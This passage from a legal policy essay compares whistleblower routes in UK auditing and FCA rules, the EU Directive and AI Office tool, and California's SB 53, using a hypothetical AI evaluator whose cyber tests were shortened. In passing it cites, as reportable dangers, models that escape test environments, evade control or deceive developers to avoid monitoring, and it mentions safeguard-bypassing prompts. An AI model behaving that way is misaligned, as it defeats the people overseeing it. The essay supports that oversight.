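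The authority keeps its copy even if a judge stops the circulation, and may pass it in confidence to the officials responsible for company accounts, so a company that wins in court makes the statement confidential without suppressing it. A similar rule could suit the evaluator who resigned over the shortened cyber test, because a judge rather than her former employer would decide what stayed private. But the rule would need more grounds than defamation. Section 520 has no exception for trade secrets, so a company could not use it to keep her technical details from the public. It also would not cover the prompts that bypass the model's safeguards, because they are not defamatory.

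The duty to write a statement doesn't guarantee that it will be candid. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, has published advice titled *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements*, which suggests that most of them were not informative.

### The notice to the regulator and the nil return

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the second document. Under its *Part XXII Auditors and Actuaries*, an auditor must tell the regulator without delay if it resigns before its term ends, or if the firm removes it or does not reappoint it. It must also report any matter connected with its departure that it thinks the regulator should know about, or state "that there is no such matter". The FCA's *SUP 3.8 Rights and duties of auditors*, part of the rulebook for regulated firms, repeats both duties. The notice goes to the FCA for most firms, but to the Prudential Regulation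 Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, for banks, insurers and some large investment firms.

An auditor must keep its client's information confidential, but the Act lifts that duty for information the auditor gives the regulator in good faith and reasonably believes is relevant to the regulator's work. This protection continues after the appointment ends. The auditor can therefore name the account with the missing money in its notice, even if its public statement mentions only a loss of confidence in management.

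| | Public statement | Notice to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Test for what to include | What shareholders or creditors need to know | What the regulator ought to know |
| Deadline for a resigning auditor | With the resignation | Without delay |
| Readers | Shareholders and bondholders, then anyone | The FCA or the PRA, and bodies with which they may share it |
| Company's power to object | It can apply to a court | None in these rules |

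Under the nil return, an auditor that reports no concerns must tell the regulator in writing that it has none. Without this requirement, an auditor that suspected fraud and wrote nothing could later say it had never considered the question. If the audited firm collapses two years later, investigators can check the statement against the auditor's working papers to see whether it was false.

They would need to find more than poor judgement. The duty covers what the auditor "thinks ought to be drawn" to the regulator's attention, so a nil return is truthful if the auditor honestly dismissed a warning sign. But it would be hard to defend if the auditor's working papers recorded a serious suspicion.

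A universal duty also gives some cover to auditors that report a problem. All auditors must write when they leave, so a firm learns nothing merely from its own auditor having written. The evaluator needs this cover more than an audit firm does. Her former employer would suspect her if she were the only departing employee to contact an agency, but writing alone would not raise suspicion if every departing employee had to do it.

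The nil return has drawbacks too. A cautious auditor may report trivial matters to avoid being accused of a false declaration, which gives the regulator more to read. The risk of being caught in a false declaration also depends on records. An auditor keeps its own working papers, but the evaluator's logs and messages stay with the developer, so an AI agency would need the power to demand them.

The public route also has a nil return, but the public doesn't see it. The official notes on the *Companies Act 2006* explain that under the previous Act, from 1985, auditors had to make a statement only if they thought there was something relevant to report. Now an auditor that must make a statement has to say so if there is nothing shareholders or creditors need to know. For companies outside the public interest category, that statement goes to the company and the audit authority but not to the registrar.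 Someone who finds no statement on the register can't tell whether the auditor declared that it had nothing to report or didn't have to make a statement.

### Who can read what the FCA receives

Section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* bars the FCA from disclosing confidential information without consent, and the ban extends to anyone who obtains the information from the FCA. The ban covers information about any person's business or other affairs that the FCA received in the course of its work. Consent must come from whoever supplied the information and, if different, the person it concerns. An auditor therefore could not authorise publication of its own notice unless the firm also agreed. Disclosure in breach of the section is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

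Confidentiality has several exceptions. Information stops being confidential once someone has lawfully made it public, and the FCA can publish summaries that reveal nothing about any particular person. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001*, as reproduced by Better Regulation, also allow regulators, ministers and the Treasury to share confidential information with one another, and allow disclosure for criminal and certain other proceedings. The FCA can therefore pass an auditor's suspicion of fraud to prosecutors without investors learning of it.

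This protects trade secrets well, but the FCA warns in its *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1* that the Act may also limit what it can tell whistleblowers about their own reports. A whistleblower who hears nothing can't tell whether officials are investigating or have dropped the matter, and so can't judge whether to take it elsewhere. Section 348 does not stop her from sending a copy of her report to an MP, as OpenAI's whistleblowers did with Congress, though her employment contract might.

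A regulated firm must also notify the regulator when a senior manager leaves. The firm writes this notice, so the manager's reasons appear only if the firm includes them. Officials can read the notice, but the FCA's register shows the public only that the person no longer holds the post. A future employer in finance may learn of serious misconduct through a regulatory reference. *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that since September 2026 this can include substantiated bullying or harassment at firms other than banks.

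### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance sold mini-bonds, which are loans from small investors who can't easily sell them on. It collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to roughly 11,600 people. Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, investigated the FCA's role and concluded in December 2020 that it had not supervised the firm effectively.

Neil Liversidge, a financial adviser, warned the FCA about the firm in November 2015, more than three years before the collapse. Members of the public also rang the FCA's contact centre, some of them suspecting fraud. Call handlers reassured some callers that the FCA had authorised the firm, or wrongly told them that a compensation scheme protected their money. Like Madoff's customers, these investors took a regulator's involvement as a sign of safety.

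The limits of the FCA's remit partly explain the failure. London Capital & Finance had FCA authorisation, but issuing mini-bonds did not require it. FCA staff concentrated on the small part of the business that they regulated and paid too little attention to the part that was losing people's money. An agency could neglect the evaluator's complaint in the same way if it checked only whether the shortened test broke a rule.

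The confidential duty on auditors also failed. While auditing the firm's accounts for the year to April 2016, PwC came to suspect that the firm might be involved in fraud. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate, but it never reported its suspicion to the FCA, although the law required it to. The FCA fined PwC £15 million in August 2024, the first time it had fined an audit firm. The duty applies while an auditor is still in office and does not require a nil return, which is a declaration that there is nothing to report. If PwC had been required to make one each year, someone there would have had to decide whether it could sign.

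It is unclear whether the public route would have done better. Because bondholders are creditors, an auditor that resigned over such a suspicion should have mentioned it in its section 519 statement, and many bondholders would then have received a copy. But the auditor decides what creditors need to know, and an auditor unwilling to tell a regulator in confidence seems unlikely to tell thousands of investors.

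The FCA apologised and accepted all nine recommendations that Gloster addressed to it. She wanted call handlers to pass on allegations of fraud even when they concerned unregulated business, and supervisors to look at a firm's business as a whole. She also recommended training staff to find signs of fraud in a firm's accounts.

### Whistleblowing reports by outcome

The FCA does not count auditors' notices separately in its whistleblowing figures, so outsiders can't compare what auditors tell the FCA with what auditors publish. The figures do show what the FCA does with confidential reports in general. Its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) covers 1,375 new reports, 22 per cent more than the year before, and 1,252 closed ones. The table shows the outcomes for that year and for the first two quarters of 2026. The annual total also includes the first quarter of 2026.

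| Outcome of closed reports | April 2025 to March 2026 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant action | 59 (5%) | 23 (9%) | 56 (14%) |
| Lesser action to reduce harm | 464 (37%) | 80 (30%) | 114 (29%) |
| Informed the FCA's work, no direct action | 662 (53%) | 135 (51%) | 193 (49%) |
| No sign of harm | 43 (3%) | 5 (2%) | 14 (4%) |
| Other | 24 (2%) | 22 (8%) | 18 (5%) |
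| Total closed | 1,252 | 265 | 395 |

Significant action means enforcement, restrictions on a firm or individual, or a review by a "skilled person", an outside expert who examines the firm and reports to the FCA. Lesser action may be only a letter asking for information. Skilled-person reviews would be useful to an AI agency with few technical staff, because the agency could order an independent laboratory to run the missing third week of the evaluator's tests instead of interpreting the logs itself.

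The number of significant actions rose from eight between April and June 2025 to 56 in the same months of 2026. But as Chmiel points out, the share of closed reports that led to either kind of action fell only slightly, from 44.3 to 43.0 per cent. The FCA may be treating similar reports more severely, or a few long investigations may have ended together. Several people can report the same firm, so the 56 reports may concern fewer than 56 firms. Of the year's 24 "other" outcomes, 22 fell in its last three months, which suggests that staff began to sort cases differently around the start of 2026.

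About half of all closed reports "informed our work" without direct action. Outsiders can't check what this means, because section 348 prevents the FCA from publishing the cases. The category may include both reports that helped staff spot a pattern across several firms and reports that staff only read and filed.

Even so, the FCA publishes more about outcomes than the SEC does. Its 42 per cent rate of direct action for the year includes letters to firms, which are much easier to achieve than the large penalty an SEC award requires, so the rate looks high beside the SEC's few awards.

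In 2025/26, 68 per cent of whistleblowers gave the FCA their contact details. The FCA takes this as a sign of trust. It may also mean that people expect an anonymous report to achieve less.

The FCA's workload is still growing. During the year, the FCA closed 123 fewer reports than it received. It then closed more than it received between April and June, but new reports rose from 333 in that quarter to 414 in the next (Rhodes, 2026, *Andrew Gething Links FCA Whistleblowing Rise to 36.5% Surge*).

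### Complaints from the FCA's whistleblowers

Some whistleblowers are much less content than the number who give their names suggests. Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which over 71 per cent of respondents were "extremely or somewhat dissatisfied" with how the FCA had handled their reports. According to Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026), the FCA approached only 68 of the period's 1,041 whistleblowers and 21 replied, so the percentage represents about 15 people. Even if the 21 had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 50 to 86 per cent. The sample was not random, and people with a grievance may have been keener to answer. The result is therefore a poor measure of how most whistleblowers felt, though it is a reason to run a proper survey.

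Other complaints have been about confidentiality. According to Akin, MPs rebuked the FCA in 2019 for failing to protect whistleblowers' anonymity. Two whistleblowers later complained about how the FCA's chair handled their communications, and the FCA promised improvements after an internal review in 2024.

The criticism returned in October 2026, after the death of Simon Andriesz, a whistleblower who had reported to the FCA. A parliamentary group on investment fraud called for an independent investigation and published testimony from other whistleblowers about delay, retaliation and poor treatment. The FCA gave the review to Lea Paterson, a new non-executive member of its own board. After MPs objected, it widened the review to cover whether it had met its legal duties, and gave her outside legal support. Her final report is due in spring 2027.

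The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, defended its approach in Norman (2026), *We have to take difficult decisions with whistleblowers, says FCA boss*. The FCA's general counsel wrote that it had given feedback on each of the 1,252 reports it closed. The FCA has also reorganised its whistleblowing team and introduced a new system for recording cases and passing them to the right staff. These changes address the problem of warnings not reaching anyone who can act on them, but they can do less about the silence whistleblowers complain of, because section 348 still limits what the FCA can write in a closing letter.

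## The European Union's three tiers: employer, authority, public

Whistleblowers in the European Union are partly protected from the silence that the FCA's whistleblowers complain of, because the authority must reply by a deadline. If it hasn't taken appropriate action by then, a whistleblower can publish what she knows and keep her legal protection.

These rules come from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive binds governments, not companies, so each member state had to pass its own law meeting the Directive's minimum standards by December 2021. Member states could also protect whistleblowers more generously.

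### Reporting to the employer or an authority

Every company with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel for reports. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why. Governments must encourage whistleblowers who don't fear retaliation to use this channel if the company can fix the problem, but nobody has to use it before going to an authority.

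A company must open its internal reporting channel to current workers but can decide whether to accept reports from former ones. The evaluator who resigned over the shortened cyber test might therefore be unable to use it and have to start with an authority.

Each government chooses which authorities receive reports and must give them "adequate resources". An authority has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to tell the whistleblower how it is responding, or six if the case justifies the delay. It must later tell her the outcome of any investigation. The European Union explains in the Directive's recitals that it set the deadline because problems need prompt attention and a slow authority may provoke "unnecessary public disclosures".

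Governments may let authorities close reports that are clearly minor or that repeat old ones without new information. The authority must give reasons for closing a report, and the whistleblower can challenge the decision in court. The power to close repetitive reports would help the SEC with the two people who send it thousands of tips a year. Authorities may also deal with the most serious reports first when many arrive at once, but this doesn't extend the deadline for the others.

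### When publication is protected

Under Article 15, a person who publishes information about a breach keeps her protection if any one of these conditions is met:

- she reported to an authority, whether or not she told the company first, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage;
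- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively.

Publication is therefore mainly a remedy for an authority's failure. Under such a rule, Leyla Wydler, the broker who warned the SEC about Stanford Financial Group in 2003, could have published her warning with legal protection by 2004, five years before the SEC sued.

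Missing the deadline matters only if the authority has also failed to take appropriate action, which a court would judge by objective criteria. A letter sent on the last day would not count as appropriate action if nobody had assessed the allegation. But a reasoned decision that the breach was minor might count, and a whistleblower who published anyway could lose her protection.

Someone who reports first to the company and then to an authority may have to wait six to nine months before publishing under the first condition. The evaluator's model had been on the market for a month when she resigned, so the company might have replaced it by the time she could publish.

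She could publish at once if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent. But she doesn't know whether the third week of tests would have found anything, so she would struggle to show that her belief was reasonable. An evaluator would have a much stronger case if her tests had found that the model could attack a power grid and her managers had released it anyway.

It is less clear whether a staff shortage at the authority would allow her to publish immediately. The Directive's examples of a poor prospect are cases where someone may destroy the evidence or where the authority is colluding with the offender. The prospect must also be poor because of "the particular circumstances of the case", and a general staff shortage doesn't fit that wording well. She would probably have to send her report and wait for the deadline to pass before publishing.

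The regulator's capacity therefore largely determines when a whistleblower may go public. This gives developers a reason to want a well-funded regulator, because if it neglects a report, the law may let the whistleblower publish the developer's secrets.

### Trade secrets, names and careers

A whistleblower who meets the Directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, as long as she reasonably believed that revealing the information was necessary to expose the breach. European trade-secret law then treats the disclosure as lawful. This protection does not extend to superfluous details. An authority that receives trade secrets may use or disclose them only as far as necessary to follow up the report.

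Which disclosures are necessary depends on who receives them. Officials may need the prompts that bypassed the model's safeguards to check the evaluator's account, but the public can understand that the company cut the test short without seeing them. The Directive could therefore protect her for sending the prompts to an authority but not for giving them to a newspaper. A British judge can decide this in advance for an auditor's statement, but no judge would do so for her. She would have to make the choice herself and defend it if the company sued.

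Only authorised staff may learn who the whistleblower is, unless she agrees or the law requires disclosure for an investigation or a trial. Before a legally required disclosure, the authority must tell her and explain why in writing, unless doing so would jeopardise the proceedings. It must also protect the identity of the manager she accuses while the investigation lasts. It must protect the identities of any colleagues she mentions, who are also protected against retaliation.

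The Directive covers former workers who report what they learned in the job. It forbids several reprisals that can follow someone who has left, such as bad references, industry-wide blacklisting and damage to their reputation on social media. A claimant has to show only that she reported and then suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that it had a justified reason for its actions. An American claimant, by contrast, generally has to show a link between the report and the harm.

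No contract can waive the rights in the Directive, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not stop a European employee from reporting a breach. But the Directive would not protect general criticism, which Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to stay free to make.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Article 87, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The article took effect on 2 August 2026. A month earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) had postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not change the start date for whistleblower protection.

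The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, more than eight months before Article 87 took effect. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that, until then, the law would not protect people from employer retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act. Some were already protected because the conduct they reported also broke other European laws, such as those on product safety or privacy, but everyone else had to rely on staying anonymous.

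The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models, or AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the eligible group as anyone who learned the information through work, which would include people who have since left.

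A whistleblower can submit a report and supporting documents in any official EU language without giving a name. The tool gives her a secure inbox where officials can post questions and updates, and she can answer without revealing who she is. An anonymous source at the SEC has to communicate through a lawyer. The AI Office promises to:

- confirm receipt within seven working days;
- say within 14 working days whether it has the power to handle the case;
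- report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The evaluator could use the tool from California, provided her report concerned a model that the AI Act covers. But Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that the AI Office cannot protect workers in the United States from retaliation. Irish law would have to protect a colleague in the company's Dublin office who sent the same report.

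The deadline is also legally weaker for the AI Office, a European body that has promised to follow it, because the Directive imposes it on national authorities. People who report to European bodies get the same protection as those who report to national ones, so a court would probably let a whistleblower publish if the AI Office failed to act in time. But the company could argue that the Article 15 deadline applies only to national authorities. The whistleblower could also report to a national authority as a precaution, but that authority would have to pass the report on, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

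People outside the industry can use a separate complaints tool, but the European Commission requires their names and contact details. The tool covers only certain AI systems, not developers' duties for general-purpose models, so someone who read the evaluator's published statement could not use it to complain that the company had tested its model too little. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain that the developer has breached those duties, but they must send the Commission a signed form.

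### Staffing and the deadline

Three designated staff members receive all reports sent through the whistleblower tool, according to AIWI, which helped draft the tool's policies. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, so the three can call on colleagues. But that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has many other duties.

Three people could soon fall behind. Suppose that each of them needs ten working days to assess a technical report, and that a three-month period has 63 working days. Together they can assess about

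3 × 63 ÷ 10 ≈ 19 reports

every three months. If 30 reports arrive in each period, 22 will be waiting after six months, and a new one will take about three and a half months to reach the front of the queue. After a year 44 will be waiting, and the delay will be nearly seven months, longer than even the extended deadline. These figures are invented, but under the Directive such a backlog could give whistleblowers the right to publish.

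The July regulation requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the regulation sets no staffing number and leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process.

The AI Office has strong powers to check a report. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and have independent experts evaluate it, so it could order the missing third week of cyber tests. For products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, the July regulation also lets the AI Office question staff during inspections and order the company to keep its data. But it can inspect only premises in the European Union, which is a serious limit if the logs and most of the staff are in California.

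Outsiders can't yet judge how well this works. Member states must send the Commission annual figures on reports and their outcomes where those figures are available centrally, but the AI Office has no such duty. The Commission gives no count of reports on its page about the whistleblower tool, so it discloses less than the FCA does about the reports it receives. The Commission also does not appear to have announced any action based on a report since protection began in August, though an investigation could be confidential. A report sent on the first day of protection was due a reply in early November 2026, or in early February 2027 if the AI Office needed the longer period.

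### Danger without a breach

The Directive protects people who report breaches, which it defines as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. A whistleblower can report a reasonable suspicion without proof, and can report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to. If the evaluator suspected that the company was about to release the model unlawfully, she could have reported it when her managers ended the tests, a month or more before she resigned.

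The AI Act makes some dangerous conduct unlawful. It has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole that could spread widely (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks (SpringLex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024).

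So a complaint that a company released a dangerous model without proper tests can often also count as a report of a breach. The evaluator would need reasonable grounds to think that two weeks of cyber tests fell short of the state of the art. Developers can use an official code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55, and an employee can compare her company's conduct with that code.

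It is less clear how the AI Act applies to models that a company has not released. The Act's text, available on AGORA, a database of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks including those from a model's "development". One possible reading reconciles the two provisions by requiring a developer to deal with risks from the development of any model it puts on the European market, but not of a model it keeps to itself. On that reading, an employee who saw an unreleased model break out of its test environment might have no breach of the AI Act to report.

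| Warning | Is it a report of a breach? |
|---|---|
| The company told the AI Office that it had finished a test it cut short | Almost certainly |
| The company released a model after too little testing | Probably, if she reasonably suspects that the tests fell short of Article 55 |
| A model behaves dangerously, but the company keeps it for internal research | Unclear, because of the exclusion for work before release |
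| The company is racing recklessly towards superintelligence | Probably not, unless she can link the race to a duty it has broken |

The Directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. A whistleblower could argue that a developer defeats the purpose of the AI Act if it keeps its most dangerous model off the market while using it to build the next one. But Article 87 applies the Directive to "infringements" of the Act. A court could decide that this brings in the Directive's whole definition of a breach, or that it covers only conduct the Act forbids.

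Most of the public statements of September 2026 would not qualify under either reading, because the Directive is not meant to protect reports of information that is already fully public.

The AI Office will look at a wider range of warnings than the Directive protects. AIWI quotes the Office's invitation to report "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", and expects the Office to give feedback even when nobody has broken the law. An employee could therefore report lawful conduct anonymously. But if her employer identified and punished her, the Directive might not protect her, and the Office would have no breach to act on.

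### Halet v Luxembourg

European human rights law can protect someone who reveals lawful conduct. Raphaël Halet worked for PwC in Luxembourg, where his team handled clients' tax returns. In 2012 he gave a journalist 14 returns from multinational companies and two covering letters. A former colleague had already leaked documents showing how such companies legally used Luxembourg to reduce their taxes. Halet lost his job, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The court thought the returns added too little to the public debate to outweigh the harm to PwC.

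In February 2023, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that Luxembourg had violated Halet's freedom of expression. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all EU member states. The judges considered whether Halet had another effective channel, whether the documents were authentic and whether he had acted in good faith. They then weighed the public interest in the documents against the harm from disclosing them, and considered how severe his punishment was.

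The judges in Halet's case gave most weight to information about unlawful acts, less to conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, and least to matters that only provoke a public debate about whether there is any harm. Halet's documents could be of public interest without revealing a crime or even starting the debate.

The Luxembourg court had considered only PwC's loss, but the judges also counted the harm to its clients and to the public's interest in professional secrecy. PwC's reputation had suffered at first, though nobody had shown that the damage lasted. The judges concluded that the public interest in the documents outweighed all of this harm.

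They accepted that an employee may go straight to the press when the conduct she is reporting is lawful and part of her employer's normal business. A manager is unlikely to stop something the company does every day, and an authority has no breach to pursue. The same reasoning could apply to an employee who thinks her company is building superintelligence recklessly but legally.

*Halet* offers less certain protection than the Directive, because a whistleblower who relies on it has to predict how judges will balance several interests. Under the Directive, a whistleblower who waits for the deadline can make a reasonable guess about whether she may publish. The final ruling in Halet's own case came more than ten years after he handed over the returns.

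The balance also depends on what a whistleblower publishes. The evaluator's paragraph of disagreement would add to public debate and do the company little harm. Publishing the prompts could do serious harm while adding almost nothing to the debate. If she published both, the harm from the prompts might remove the protection she would have had for publishing the paragraph alone.

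## California's confidential reports and other American AI laws

California protects some warnings about lawful conduct, as the judges did in Halet's case, but only if the employee gives them in private. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, protects a safety employee who tells the state's Attorney General about a catastrophic danger, even if no rule has been broken. It doesn't protect her if she tells a newspaper instead, even if the danger is imminent.

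### Who can report

The evaluator who resigned over the shortened cyber test was probably a "covered employee" while she worked for the developer. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most people whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered. A court could still limit the term to the team that handles catastrophic risks.

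Her coverage is less clear now that she has left, because the statute doesn't mention former employees. Judges must interpret it liberally, though, so she could argue that it protects reports about a job she has left. Her case would be much easier if she had reported the day before she resigned. SB 53 also forbids a developer from signing a contract with a covered employee that prevents protected reports, so the company could not lawfully include such a clause in an exit agreement she signed before her last day.

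An earlier draft of *SB 53* protected contractors. According to a state Assembly committee's analysis of *SB 53*, legislators removed them to answer opponents, and also dropped compulsory independent audits. The published versions in the record of *SB 53* show that legislators also replaced "an employee" with "a covered employee". These changes matter because developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that independent evaluation organisations also lost their protection at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an outside evaluator from reporting a danger that the company has ignored.

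Employees outside the safety teams have narrower protection. Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training, so he would probably not have been a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would have protected him if he had reported a violation of SB 53 to a government agency, but not if he had reported a danger that broke no law.

| Who reports | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger without a violation |
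|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | Protected | Protected |
| Other employee | Protected by the general law | Not protected |
| Former safety employee | Unclear | Unclear |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

### What the employee must believe

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count towards the billion. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of these ways:

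- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the development and internal use of a model as well as its release. An employee who saw an unreleased model break out of its test environment could therefore have a clearer basis for reporting the incident under California law than under the European Union's AI Act.

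The evaluator's team was testing for autonomous cyberattacks, so her subject fits the definition. But she would also need some reason to think that the model could cause harm on this scale, and a cancelled week of tests gives her little. LawAI fears that the threshold will deter people, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk that precisely. It also points out that the definition excludes hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, as well as cyberattacks directed by a person, whatever their size.

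She has a better chance of showing a violation, such as the company breaking a promise in its published safety framework. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. If the company's summary presented two weeks of tests as the full programme, she could report a misleading statement. The company would have a defence if it had made the statement in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

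### Where the report goes

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. An employee who sent a copy of her report to a senator, as OpenAI's whistleblowers did in 2024, might therefore not be protected for sending that copy.

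LawAI also criticises the law for not requiring the Attorney General to keep reports confidential, but this is only partly right, because covered employees may use an existing whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during their initial review of a call, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of *SB 53*. A letter to the Attorney General has no such express protection, so the hotline is probably safer.

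The exemption from public-records requests covers reports made under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so it may not cover reports from a former employee or from an engineer who relied on the general law. Other exemptions, such as the one for investigative files, might still keep those reports private.

The Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list does not mention protecting the writer's identity. A report sent to state legislators could leak, as the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter did. The evaluator would be wise to leave her colleagues' names out of her first report and supply them only if officials asked.

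From January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information from the employee reports the office has reviewed. If only two or three people report in a year, the Attorney General may be able to reveal little more than the number of reports. SB 53 doesn't require the summary to include outcomes, so it could be less informative than the FCA's figures. Even a count would be useful, though, because outsiders can't currently tell whether anyone uses the route.

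Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. The company must send a monthly update to each person who reports, and every quarter it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. A director could therefore learn about the shortened test even if managers wanted to keep it quiet. LawAI doubts that the channel will be anonymous in practice, because few people can use it and the law doesn't stop the company from trying to identify who made a report. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but to win a retaliation case under SB 53 she needs reasonable cause for her belief. She could use the channel correctly and still have no claim if her employer identified her and retaliated.

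### What developers publish

Developers must give their own account in public. A large developer must review its published framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The summaries it publishes with each model must include the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The company may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Nobody has to approve redactions in advance, so a company could be tempted to hide embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret. An employee's report is one of the few ways the Attorney General could find out. If the evaluator reported that a redacted passage only gave the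 length of the cyber tests, officials would know which document to seek, and the law would have required the company to keep it.

The public sees much less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of the risks from these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office must restrict access to the summaries. If an employee were worried about an unreleased model, there would be little public information for her account to confirm or contradict.

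### The federal immunity for trade secrets

SB 53 limits what an employer can do to a covered employee, but the prompts and scores in the evaluator's statement may still be trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)), an individual is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it from the public.

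The immunity also covers former employees, so her resignation doesn't affect it. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that leaves it out can't claim extra damages or legal fees if it later sues the employee or contractor under the Act.

This immunity does not cover publication. If the evaluator posted the prompts, the company could sue her for revealing its secrets, even if she acted for the public's benefit. She would not need the immunity to publish her paragraph of disagreement, although her contract might still restrict what she could say. The law therefore gives anyone with technical evidence a strong reason to send it to an official, whether or not they expect the official to understand it.

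But the immunity covers only suspected violations of law. An employee who confidentially warned about a lawful danger could be protected from retaliation under SB 53 and still lack the federal immunity if the warning revealed a trade secret. A company that sued over such a warning would risk a retaliation claim, but the employee would have to trust a court to treat the lawsuit as retaliation. A careful lawyer would probably advise the evaluator to report the shortened test as a suspected breach of the company's framework, if she honestly believed it was one.

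She would also need to choose an American official, because the immunity covers disclosure to a "Federal, State, or local government official", which doesn't obviously include a European one. Ganz and Koch suggest that employees in the United States might turn to the European AI Office if they find no expertise at home, but someone in California who uploaded secret prompts to the Office's whistleblower tool might have no immunity in an American court. The Act also wouldn't excuse her for obtaining documents unlawfully, for example by opening files she had no permission to see.

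### Reprisals and penalties

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

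SB 53 makes such disputes easier for an employee to win. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the company to stop while the case continues, and must consider whether its conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. But child-safety concerns are unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so someone who raised them would probably also need to have reported a violation of the law.

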